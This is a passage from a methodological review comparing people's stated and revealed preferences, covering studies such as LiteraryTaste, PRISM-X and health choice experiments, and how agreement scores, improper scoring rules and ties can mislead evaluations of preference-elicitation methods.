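In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers' descriptions of their tastes help a model predict their choices. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value in a text, then each made 100 choices between two passages of about 150 words. A model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used the survey answers reached only 62%, or 63% for readers whose choices it had never seen. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences had limited value for prediction.

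The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers tested the first model after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best result on the ten test pairs. A model that guessed at random each time would average about 74% under this procedure. Successive versions of one model make similar predictions, so the procedure presumably inflated the first model's result by less than that, but the 75.8% is still too high by an unknown amount. A simpler model, trained on the same data without this selection step, predicted about 62% of choices, no better than the best survey-based model.

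OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 61.4% of choices correctly, whether it was given a reader's survey answers and demographic details or a profile that another language model had written from 90 of the reader's choices. It may have got some of these right by predicting what most people like. The results from the 60 readers are therefore weak evidence that choices are a better basis for prediction than descriptions, and they don't clearly show that the descriptions helped.

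In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years. Participants had originally written a few sentences about how a chatbot should behave, and 92% agreed that this statement still reflected their preferences. Their priorities therefore seem to have been stable, at least in the sense that they still accepted them. Seeing their old statements may have encouraged people to agree, but 47% made edits, most of them small.

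Each participant then compared four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people chose each version's first response as the best of the four.

| Version of the model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Prompted with information about the individual | 17.7% |

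The prompted version did worse than the generic one, but half of the participants in this condition got a model prompted with only their demographic details. Their average rating was 52 out of 100. For the others, the prompt also included a profile based on their statement and past conversations, and the average was 59. The generic model's rating also works out at about 59. The profiles apparently helped little, but there is no sign that they did harm, so the prompted version's lower rating doesn't show that people's descriptions of themselves are misleading.

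Longer responses were also more likely to be chosen, with each additional 100 characters multiplying the odds by 1.57. The prompted version wrote the shortest first responses, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained on PRISM ratings. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted version was no longer significantly less likely to be chosen than the generic one. Even a profile that described someone's tastes correctly could have made the prompted version less likely to be chosen by shortening its responses.

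Adapting the model to individuals also added little to training on everyone's ratings, only 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues likewise found that none of their ways of using the sliders noticeably improved predictions of held-out rankings. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points. (That a model can score well without knowing anything about the individual is a problem for agreement scores generally.)

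Written priorities did better in an experiment with a narrower subject. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One of the lotteries could determine a bonus payment, so people had a reason to write carefully. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 71% of people's later choices from the instructions and 74% from the 13 earlier choices. Just two earlier choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did.

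Instructions written by a language model rather than participants predicted choices about as well as the 13 choices did. A short text can therefore hold the relevant information, although people may not know what to put in it. When asked whether an AI should rely on their instructions or their choices, participants picked the more accurate source about as often as they would have by guessing.

### What a low correlation can mean

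Suppose the news service finds a correlation of only 0.24 between readers' depth sliders and the weights it has fitted to their choices. That correlation depends on at least three things: how well readers know their own priorities, how well the service's measure of depth matches what readers mean by the word, and how precisely the service can estimate each reader's weight. If the errors are independent, the observed correlation is roughly the product of the three, so it can be low even when readers know what they want.

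| Main problem | Self-knowledge | Match of measures | Precision | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers misjudge their priorities | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| The service measures the wrong thing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| The service has too few choices per reader | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The service should distrust the sliders in the first case, change its measure of depth in the second, and collect more choices in the third.

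A precision of 0.3 is realistic. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each. Chen and colleagues simulated data with the same design, in which people really differed in how much they valued length. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.044 with weights from the other half. Using all the conversations would raise this reliability to about 0.08. Even if people reported their weights perfectly, their reports could be expected to correlate with these estimates at no more than the square root of that reliability, 0.29. Participants who knew exactly how much length mattered to them would therefore still seem to have little insight. The same calculation suggests that a reliability of 0.5 would take more than 60 conversations per person.

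Lack of data doesn't explain the main result about the sliders, however. Chen and colleagues estimated γ from all participants together, so having few conversations per person made the estimate less precise but did not pull it toward zero. People's weights on coherence, for example, had an estimated standard deviation of 2.7 rating points. If the sliders had tracked these differences perfectly, an increase of one standard deviation in stated importance would have raised the weight by 2.7 points. The estimated increase was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.18. Either people's sliders barely reflected what they rewarded, or the measure of coherence missed what people meant by good writing.

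The rise from 0.09 to 0.93 when the researchers switched to other people's perceptions favours the second explanation. But averages of many people's perceptions contain less random error than a single text feature, which could account for some of the rise. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two. The perceptions also described each language model as a whole rather than the particular response a person was rating.

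Badly matched measures can also produce a gap between stated and revealed preferences for news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults divided a budget of coins among types of content, then had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving it no more than one coin. But the coins measure how much of each type of content people want relative to the rest. Someone can want only a little gossip in their feed and still click on the one piece they see, because a click shows only that the post caught their attention.

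People may also have different priorities on different occasions. In PRISM, length had a larger effect on ratings when people discussed controversial topics or wrote longer messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that one person's weight on length varied about as much between conversations as average weights varied between people. A reader might want a long article on Sunday and a short one on Monday, so no single slider position would describe both preferences. Differences between people remained after the researchers allowed for the type of conversation and the length of the message, so context is only part of the explanation.

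When a reader's sliders and fitted weights differ, the error can also be in the weights, for the reason Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrated with a student choosing a university.

Nisbett and Wilson could still be right about some influences. Morris and colleagues show that people can know how much weight they give each attribute, but under unusually easy conditions, with labelled attributes and 100 choices from each person for the researcher to analyse. PRISM can't be used to fairly test whether people know how length affects their chatbot ratings, because its survey had no question about how long they wanted responses to be. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people in advance about both general qualities and concrete features, then varying those features in the responses they rate. If people's answers about length still didn't predict their ratings after several dozen conversations each,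 poor self-knowledge would be a much more convincing explanation.

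## Do hypothetical choices predict real choices and good outcomes?

Readers who judge test articles for the news service can say yes to a long investigation without having to read it. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would choose or pay and what they actually do. Most of the reference answers described so far could have this bias, because few of them committed the respondent to a real choice.

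Some people overstate on purpose. Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis* that truthful answers may not be a person's best strategy when nothing is at stake. For example, a reader who wants the service to keep its investigative team has a reason to claim they read everything the team publishes. Others answer sincerely but forget how little time or money they will have when they make the real choice.

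### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually measure the gap by comparing what people say they would pay with what they offer under a procedure that rewards honesty. In one such procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, a reader states the most they would pay for a month's subscription, say $8, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is $5, the reader must buy at that price, and if it is $10, there is no sale. A reader who values the subscription at $8 but says $12 risks having to pay $10, and one who says $4 risks missing the chance to buy at $5.

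*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 comparisons of hypothetical and real values from 77 studies. Hypothetical values were 21% higher on average, although they were lower in 16 of the comparisons. The gap was wider for specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to choose, than for everyday ones.

The true average overstatement may be higher than 21%. Schmidt and Bijmolt say they analysed natural logarithms of the ratios, but the values they print for two excluded studies, where people overstated eightfold and ninefold, are base-10 logarithms. If the whole analysis used base 10, the average would be about 54%.

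Other meta-analyses find larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 87 studies and finds that hypothetical values overstate real ones by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports that hypothetical values averaged 3.2 times the real ones, ranging from 0.7 to 11.8 times, but its pooled estimate is only 1.79. A few extreme studies probably explain much of that difference, because a simple average of ratios gives overstatement more influence than understatement. If people in one study state double what they pay and people in another state half, the average ratio is 1.25, even though the two errors are proportionally equal.

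Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, looked for ways to reduce the gap across 131 studies. Three techniques helped:

- "cheap talk", a script that warns people about the tendency to overstate
- "consequentiality", which stresses that honest answers matter
- a follow-up question about how certain people are of their answers

*Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, in Quality Assurance Magazine, reports that consequentiality reduced the difference by 95%. That figure is probably optimistic for any one survey, since studies that use a technique may also differ in other ways from those that don't. Earlier trials of such techniques had mixed results.

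### Choices that may be carried out

A more direct remedy is to give the answers consequences. Marketing researchers often use conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly among products described by their features and price, and a model estimates how much each feature affects their choices. In 2005, Min Ding and colleagues proposed an incentive-aligned version. After the last question, the researcher picks one of the person's choices at random and carries it out. Because any choice could be picked, people have a reason to treat every one as real.

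Ding and colleagues tried this with meal specials in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Models fitted to choices that could be carried out predicted real meal choices better than models fitted to hypothetical choices, and a second study with snacks gave the same result. The news service could copy the design by telling readers that it will pick one of their 15 choices and ask them to read the article they chose before they leave.

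The method is practical only if the researcher can supply whatever the person chooses. In 2007, Ding suggested a variant that needs only one real product. The researcher uses a person's choices to estimate what they would pay for that product, then enters the estimate in a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery.

Some distortions also remain when the stakes are real. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants still contradicted themselves when they played their bets for money, so the form of a question can matter even when the answer has consequences. A reader who has agreed to spend ten minutes on one of two articles also lacks options they would have at home, such as spending the evening with friends instead of reading the news.

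### Does the best method change when the test becomes real?

A comparison of two elicitation methods can still be valid despite a large hypothetical bias if the bias affects both methods equally. Suppose the news service scores its two methods, chat and paired choices, against readers' stated judgments and later against what the same readers actually read.

| Reference | Chat | Paired choices | Better method |
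|---|---|---|---|
| Stated judgments | 78% | 74% | Chat, by 4 points |
| Actual reading, if both scores fall by 15 points | 63% | 59% | Chat, by 4 points |
| Actual reading, if they fall by 19 and 11 points | 59% | 63% | Paired choices, by 4 points |

The average fall is 15 points in both cases, but the ranking reverses in only one. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) makes this point about experiments in general. The usual measures of hypothetical bias are useful when a researcher only wants to estimate a level, such as a price, but they don't show whether the difference between two experimental conditions would be the same with real stakes. A comparison of elicitation methods measures such a difference, so the size of the average bias doesn't show whether its result would hold.

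Schmidt and Bijmolt provide the nearest thing to a test. They compared direct questions, such as "What is the most you would pay?", with indirect methods, mainly conjoint analysis, which infer the price from choices. Many marketing researchers believed that indirect methods were more accurate because they resemble shopping. One pricing textbook held that direct questioning "should never be accepted as a valid methodology". Measured against real payments, direct questions did better. For everyday goods, the meta-analysis predicts an overstatement of 9% from direct questions and 19% from indirect ones. (The confusion over logarithms affects the size of this difference but not its direction.)

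The result shows that a method's resemblance to real life is a poor substitute for checking it, but it doesn't show that direct questions are better for every purpose. Conjoint analysis estimates the most a person would pay for a product by finding the price at which buying it is worth as much to them as buying nothing. If a magazine has a utility of 2.4 compared with buying nothing, and each dollar of its price lowers that by 0.3, the person would pay up to $8. If people choose "nothing" too rarely because they aren't spending real money, the estimated utility might rise to 3.0 and the price to $10. But every magazine's utility would rise by the same 0.6, so the model would still predict correctly which magazine the person prefers. A method that is worse at estimating prices could therefore be just as good at ranking articles.

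The evidence on prices is divided. Penn and Hu, who also reviewed environmental, transport and medical studies, found that choice experiments were associated with a smaller gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt reviewed only studies of consumer goods and found a larger gap for indirect methods. Both results rest largely on comparisons between studies with different products and participants. The news service would learn more by scoring its two methods against the same readers' stated judgments and actual reading.

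### Predicting health choices

Health researchers have checked hypothetical choices against real ones person by person. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose about ten times between imaginary treatments or services, usually with the option of choosing none. The researchers fit a model to these choices, use it to predict whether each person will accept a real offer, such as a vaccination, and look up what the person did.

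*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) found only eight studies that had made such a check and could combine six of them, with 844 observations in total. The models were right 75% of the time. They correctly identified 88% of the people who accepted the real offer but only 34% of those who declined it. Predicting "yes" for a random 88% of people would, on average, correctly identify 88% of those who accepted and 12% of those who declined. The surveys therefore contained some information about who would decline, but the models failed to predict most refusals. As with the errors about prices, people agree to more in a survey than they do in real life.

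*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), an update with ten studies, reports better figures of 89% for people who accepted and 52% for those who declined. The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 32% to 72%, and it falls to 39% without three studies led by the same research group.

The accuracy of individual predictions ranged from 43% to 97%. The table compares six of the 12 results with those of a simple rule that predicts the more common outcome for everybody.

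| Real choice | People | Model correct | Simple rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination (2019) | 418 | 94% | 63% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2019) | 406 | 97% | 92% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2022) | 568 | 90% | 92% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination for newborns | 247 | 80% | 84% |
| Breathing machine for sleep apnoea | 138 | 64% | 59% |
| Heart screening in pharmacies | 133 | 43% | 71% |

Of the first two results, both from *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, the vaccination result is far more impressive because many people declined, although the two look almost equally good. Across all 12 predictions, the models beat the simple rule six times and lost to it six times. The rule has an unfair advantage because it relies on knowing which outcome will be more common, which nobody knows in advance. Still, 90% accuracy is weak evidence that a model can predict choices when 92% of people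 accept.

Some of the figures may also overstate how well the surveys predict real choices. Researchers often had records of real choices for only some of the people who answered. In one study of a lifestyle programme for people with diabetes, 206 people took the survey, but the comparison with real choices covered only 54. Quaife and colleagues warn that if people who accept an offer are easier to follow up, the models will look more accurate than they are. In a study of chlamydia screening, people completed the questionnaire just before a doctor offered them the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have helped them decide, in which case it partly caused the behaviour it was used to predict.

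None of the 14 studies in the update tested the trade-offs that the models imply, such as how much people would pay for a better service, so they don't show whether the models recovered people's weights.

A Dutch study of hospital choice suggests that the weights can be badly wrong. The model predicted that 54% of cataract patients would choose a hospital known for high quality, but only 34% did. For breast cancer surgery, it predicted 59%, but the actual figure was 22%. Most of the other patients chose a nearby hospital.

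### What students like and what helps them learn

Even a real choice may not lead to a good outcome. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) compares stated preferences with an outcome people wanted, learning vocabulary for an American graduate admissions exam. A language model wrote two memory aids for each word. One for "benevolent" might link it to "benefit" and describe a kind boss who gives employees benefits.

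Over three months, 45 students used the memory aids in a flashcard app. When students got a word wrong, they saw one of its two memory aids and rated it from 1 to 5. When they got a word right, they saw both and picked the one they thought would help them learn best. The app also counted how many attempts students needed to learn a word with each memory aid. For every pair, the researchers worked out which memory aid did better on each measure and left out the ties.

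| Measures compared | Same winner | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choices and ratings | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Paired choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 |

The two kinds of stated preference agreed with each other more often than the 50% expected by chance, but neither was clearly related to learning. With 59 pairs, the margin of error around the 40.7% runs from about 28% to 53%, which includes 50%, so the result doesn't show that students preferred the worse memory aids.

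The researchers conclude that what students think is helpful isn't always what helps. That is plausible, but part of the disagreement must come from noise in the learning measure. Each word's two memory aids went to different students, and pairs had fewer than four labels on average across all three measures, so a memory aid could win because a quicker student saw it. If this made the learning measure wrong about the winner 35% of the time, students who could identify the better memory aid 70% of the time would agree with the measure on only 56% of pairs, by the formula used earlier for flip rates. Noise of that size could explain the result for ratings, but less easily the result for paired choices.

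The researchers also found almost no correlation (−0.06) between the rating a student gave a memory aid and the number of attempts that student needed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student may need many attempts at a hard word even with a good memory aid.

The study is still a warning for anyone comparing elicitation methods. If the developers of such an app used ratings as the reference answers, a method based on paired choices could score fairly well. They might then conclude that the method identifies what helps students, but the score would only measure agreement between two kinds of opinion.

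The researchers kept the opinions and trained their final model on all three measures combined, partly because a bizarre or offensive memory aid can still be effective. However, they tested the model mainly by asking GPT-4 which memory aids were better, after checking that it usually agreed with users' choices. The test therefore doesn't show whether the combined measure helped anyone learn faster.

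### Judging something after using it

People may misjudge an option because they have never tried it. Psychologists distinguish predicted utility (how much someone expects to like a thing) from experienced utility (how much they like it when they have it). *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui and Boutilier, 2008) compared the two for PowerPoint toolbars that suggested text styles. The toolbars varied in how many icons they showed and how much work the best icon would save.

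Participants compared a toolbar that always behaved the same way with a system that gave them the best possible toolbar part of the time and the worst one the rest of the time. If someone preferred a system that was at its best 70% of the time, the consistent toolbar's utility was below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further questions narrowed the range. Thirteen people answered from descriptions and screenshots. Another eight completed ten formatting tasks with each alternative before every answer, so the whole procedure took them about two hours instead of 30 minutes.

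People who used the toolbars generally valued them more highly than people who only imagined the tasks, including toolbars that offered only partial help. Hui and Boutilier think the people who imagined the tasks underestimated how much effort the suggestions would save over time. The difference between the groups was statistically significant overall, but this test compared 18 averages at once using only 21 people. Only one of the 18 differences was significant when tested separately, which is about what chance would produce.

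In a shorter procedure, nine people had a training session with the toolbar and then answered questions about descriptions. Surprisingly, they tended to value it less than people who had never used it, so a little experience seems to have moved their values further from those of the two-hour group, which had the most experience. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the session was long enough for people to find searching through icons tiresome but too short for them to see the benefits. In another short procedure, eight people had the same training but made five of the comparisons by using the toolbars. Their values were closer to those of the two-hour group.

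The samples are too small to establish this pattern, but it is a reasonable concern for the news service. A reader who tries one long investigation may learn only that it takes 40 minutes. Asking them then could give a worse answer than asking beforehand, and getting a better answer might take several weeks of reading.

Hui and Boutilier believe that judgments based on experience are closer to people's true preferences, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. Experience gave people more information, but their judgments were still stated preferences, so they didn't provide a measure of utility independent of what people said.

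### When behaviour misleads

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that it is a mistake to respond to these problems by trusting what people do whenever it conflicts with what they say, at least for preferences about large matters such as income, health and length of life.

Their first objection is that people don't always act on their preferences. Someone may believe life is priceless and still forget to fasten a seatbelt. A reader may likewise open celebrity gossip at midnight because they are tired, or read whatever is at the top of the page out of habit.

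Real choices also reflect many influences at once. Dangerous jobs often pay more, and economists have used the extra pay to estimate how much money people would accept for a higher risk of death. But dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, and the people who take them may care less than most about danger. The estimate also assumes that workers can judge small changes in the risk of dying, which people do poorly.

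Hypothetical choices avoid some of these difficulties. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two completed life stories they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied features such as household income and age at death to estimate how people traded one against the other, without the confounding factors present in data on dangerous jobs. When people saw the same pair four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time.

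That consistency doesn't rule out hypothetical bias. People may give money less weight in a hypothetical choice than in a real one, and nobody can check by having them live out both options. Random variation shows what caused a stated choice, but not whether the person would make the same choice with something at stake.

When people say they want one thing and choose another, the gap alone can't show whether their words or their choices are wrong. If a reader says they want serious journalism but opens gossip, the clicks may be lapses in self-control, or the reader may be describing the person they would like to be. Other evidence can help explain the clicks. If the reader opens far more investigations when the service moves them up the page, the earlier clicks partly reflected position. If the reader chooses to block gossip after ten o'clock and keeps the block in place, the late-night clicks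 look more like lapses.

The Dutch hospital study shows why the purpose of a comparison matters. Patients may have put convenience ahead of quality, they may not have known which hospital was better, or a doctor may have referred them to the nearest one. A health service deciding how many beds to provide next year should care mainly about where patients go, whatever the reason. If it is deciding whether to publish quality ratings, it would do better to look at what patients choose once they have the ratings and can realistically travel, because where uninformed patients went is a poor guide to what they want.

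The news service should likewise test traffic forecasts against what people actually read, provided that the articles appear as they normally would. If it promises to leave readers better informed, it should test what they know, because neither clicks nor ratings measure that. For a new kind of podcast, judgments after a few weeks of listening would probably be more useful than first impressions. If the service asks readers how it should cover suicide or name crime victims, there may be no personal choice to observe, so carefully varied hypothetical cases may be the best evidence.

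## What can a high agreement score hide?

The news service can't tell from an agreement score of 80% how much a model has learned about each reader, because the model can reach that score on easy questions or by predicting what most people like. This would be true even with ideal readers, whose answers never vary from day to day, don't depend on how the service asks, and always match what they go on to enjoy, so that any disagreement is the model's mistake.

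### Easy questions

Suppose a test has 20 pairs of articles. In 16 of them, one article is both deeper and more local than the other, so every reader who likes both qualities will choose it, however much weight they give each. Only the other four pairs require a trade-off. A model that is wrong about which quality a reader values more still gets those 16 pairs right, so it scores 80% even if it gets every trade-off wrong.

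The service then uses the model on a front page from which editors have already removed the weaker articles, so four in five decisions are trade-offs. On this page, the same model is right 20% of the time.

| Model | Score on the test | Score on the front page |
|---|---|---|
| Gets every trade-off wrong | 80% | 20% |
| Gets half the trade-offs right | 90% | 60% |
| Gets every trade-off right | 100% | 100% |

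The easy pairs also make models look more alike. The second model beats the first by 40 points on the front page but by only 10 on the test, and a small experiment could easily miss a difference of 10 points.

Easy pairs are still useful because a model that fails on them has a serious fault. If most of the service's decisions are easy, 80% is the right figure. The service can avoid the problem by reporting accuracy separately for easy pairs and trade-offs, then weighting the two figures by how often each kind of decision will come up.

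GATE's test cases were deliberately unusual. Li and colleagues wrote 28 moral scenarios to cover a wide range of moral philosophies, and 54 email addresses to probe details such as special characters and foreign letters. Such cases help show where people differ, but a real sign-up form would receive mostly ordinary addresses that everyone accepts, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate a finished product would be.

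Chatbot developers face the same issue when they test reward models, learned preference models that score responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of a popular test, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Some of the drop comes from the format, because the model must pick the one good response out of four instead of two. If its errors were independent, a model that beats any single bad response 95% of the time would beat three at once only 86% of the time.

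The top model in the new test picked the right response 98.4% of the time when the others were off topic, but only 66.3% of the time when the task was to follow a precise instruction, such as avoiding a particular letter. Its overall score is a plain average across six kinds of question, so that score depends heavily on which kinds the test includes.

### Tastes that most people share

If 75% of readers prefer the same article in each pair, a pooled model that always predicts the majority's choice scores 75% without asking the individual reader anything. An interface whose model scores 78% improves on that by only three points.

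The pooled model's 75% could also come from two very different groups of readers. If the same 25 readers out of 100 disagree with the majority on every pair, the model is always right for 75 readers and always wrong for the other 25. If different readers disagree each time, the model is right about three-quarters of the time for each reader. Personalisation would matter far more in the first group, but only the spread of individual scores would distinguish the two.

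The 20 people in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* all judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, so their answers show how similar their tastes were. On average, two participants chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.25.

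A pooled model can score well even when people often disagree with each other. Participants matched the majority on 66.9% of the choices they called weak and 77.7% of those they called strong, or about 70% overall. (This figure is slightly too high if each majority includes the participant's own vote.) Two people agree with each other less often, because either one may differ from the majority.

A real system has to predict choices between new screens, which is harder. The study's method scored 61.12% using only the other participants' choices, and 62.05% when it was also given eight of the person's own choices. Those eight choices added 0.93 points, or about 22 correct predictions out of 2,400. The strongest rival method was also given eight personal choices and scored 59.80%. The new method was already 1.3 points above that score before it used any of the person's own choices, so a reader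 who saw only the final lead of 2.2 points might give too much credit to better personalisation.

The study then tested its method on 12 new people, who compared screens that four different systems had produced for them. The screens chosen by the new method won 60.35% of their comparisons. Those chosen by a language model that had read the person's written description of their tastes won 50.9%, although both systems picked from the same 16 candidates. The paper credits the eight personal choices for the improvement. However, no system in the study picked screens using only the earlier participants' tastes, so the new method may have won mainly because it knew better what people in general like. The small gain in the first experiment makes that quite likely. (In PRISM, too, personal information added only a fraction of a point to a pooled model.)

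It is surprisingly hard to write a test that a model can't pass by relying on tastes people share. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write two answers to each of 2,830 questions. One answer covered the points that mattered to the user who had asked, and the other avoided them. If the answers differed only in how well they suited that user, a model that knew nothing about the user should have scored about 50%, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% without that information.

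Ma and colleagues suggest that the points individual users cared about overlapped with what most people would want. Another possible reason is that the rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Their annotators rated the rejected answers between 4.30 and 4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred answers. The difference is small, but a model can exploit it if it appears in most pairs.

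The news service can check for shared taste by fitting a pooled model to its other readers and reporting how much each interface improves on it. It can also swap the chat transcripts, so that the language model predicts one reader's choices from another reader's interview. If the score hardly falls, the model isn't using much that is specific to the reader.

Li and colleagues took a step in this direction by subtracting GPT-4's score before any questioning. That removes what GPT-4 could guess about people unaided, but a stranger's transcript might still have improved the guess, for example by showing which kinds of articles participants tended to like. Swapping transcripts between participants would be a stricter test.

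### Scores that reward overconfidence

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the way researchers score those probabilities can reward overconfidence. GATE's main measure, p(correct), is the average probability that the model gives to the reader's actual answer. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a reader wants an article, and readers do say yes to 70% of such articles. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.70.

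In general, if the true probability is p and the model reports q, then

expected p(correct) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Whenever p is above one half, the expected score rises steadily with q, so the best report is always 1. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, so p(correct) is improper.

Two common proper scoring rules are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The log score used here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. Lower is better for both. The table shows the example model's expected score under each rule.

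| Reported probability | p(correct), higher is better | Brier score, lower is better | Log score, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Both proper rules, the log score and the Brier score, give the best expected score for a report of 0.7, but the log score penalizes false certainty more heavily. One mistake at a reported probability of 1.0 makes the log score for the whole test infinite. Language models sometimes write "1.0", so a researcher would have to cap the probabilities, at 0.99 for instance, or use the Brier score.

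An improper scoring rule can pick the wrong interface. Suppose a model given a reader's paired choices assigns each article it recommends a 0.7 probability of being the right choice, while a model given a long and fluent chat assigns 0.95. Both are right 70% of the time, so the chat makes the model more confident but no more accurate. The chat scores better on p(correct), with 0.68 against 0.58, but worse on the Brier score, where lower is better, with 0.27 against 0.21.

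It is unclear whether this affected GATE's results. Li and colleagues also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random item the person said yes to than to a random item they said no to. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so exaggerating them can't raise it. By this measure, the general pattern of results held, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and fewer differences were statistically significant. That would make sense if confidence had contributed to the original gains. But AUROC also varied more from person to person, which would by itself make differences harder to establish. Brier scores for the same predictions would help settle this.

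A high AUROC can hide inaccurate probabilities, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks articles. A model that gave 0.51 to every article a reader wanted and 0.50 to every other article would get a perfect AUROC, but a service that sends alerts only for articles with a predicted probability of at least 0.90 would never send one.

### Strong preferences and ties

An agreement score counts every pair equally, whether the reader can hardly tell the two items apart or cares a great deal about the difference. Suppose a test has eight pairs whose utilities differ by 0.1 and two whose utilities differ by 2. A model that gets only the eight close pairs right scores 80%, but the reader loses 4 units of utility from its mistakes. A model that gets only the other two pairs right scores 20%, but the reader loses only 0.8 units.

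Weighting each pair by the strength of the reader's preference is an imperfect remedy because strength is hard to compare between people. In the study of mobile screens, participants said whether the screen they chose was "better" or "much better" than the other. One participant chose "much better" 0.17% of the time and another 93.67%. Giving extra weight to strong choices would have made the score depend mostly on the people who used that label often. Giving each person the same total weight would reduce this problem.

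Another option is to test only strong preferences, but that tends to favour pooled models. Participants' strong choices matched the majority about 11 percentage points more often than their weak ones did, so removing the weak choices would also remove many of the cases where people differ.

Some readers will have no preference between two articles. The study of mobile screens offered no neutral answer, so participants had to choose one even when they were indifferent. Suppose a reader has no preference on 20 of 100 pairs, and a model predicts 80% of the reader's real preferences correctly but never predicts a tie. The model scores 80% if the researcher excludes the ties and 64% if the researcher counts them as errors.

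| Treatment of the 20 ties | Model's expected score |
|---|---|
| The reader must choose, and does so at random | 74% |
| The researcher leaves the ties out | 80% |
| "No preference" counts as an answer the model should have predicted | 64% |

Each treatment is defensible, but using one for the chat and another for the paired choices could create a difference of up to 16 points between two equally good interfaces.

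*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models' own preferences, shows how large the effect of a neutral option can be. The researchers asked 24 models to choose between pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked 16 values for each model. They made a second ranking from the models' decisions in 3,000 hypothetical dilemmas, which they call revealed preferences, and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

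When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation generally rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one version of Meta's Llama. When they could give those answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, which explains much of the low correlations. For the abstract questions, this removed weak preferences that might have gone either way. But many models answered the dilemmas neutrally so often that few decisions remained, and a ranking of 16 values based on a handful of decisions is mostly noise. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models acted against their stated values. The experiment also doesn't show that people would respond in the same way, but the arithmetic of leaving out ties is the same for them.

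A test can check whether a model recognises ties. One part of *RewardBench 2* uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The model with the highest overall score got 81.2 on this part, while a model that ranked third overall got 90.6. A test made up only of pairs with a clear winner would not have revealed the top model's weakness on ties.

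### When a system acts on the predictions

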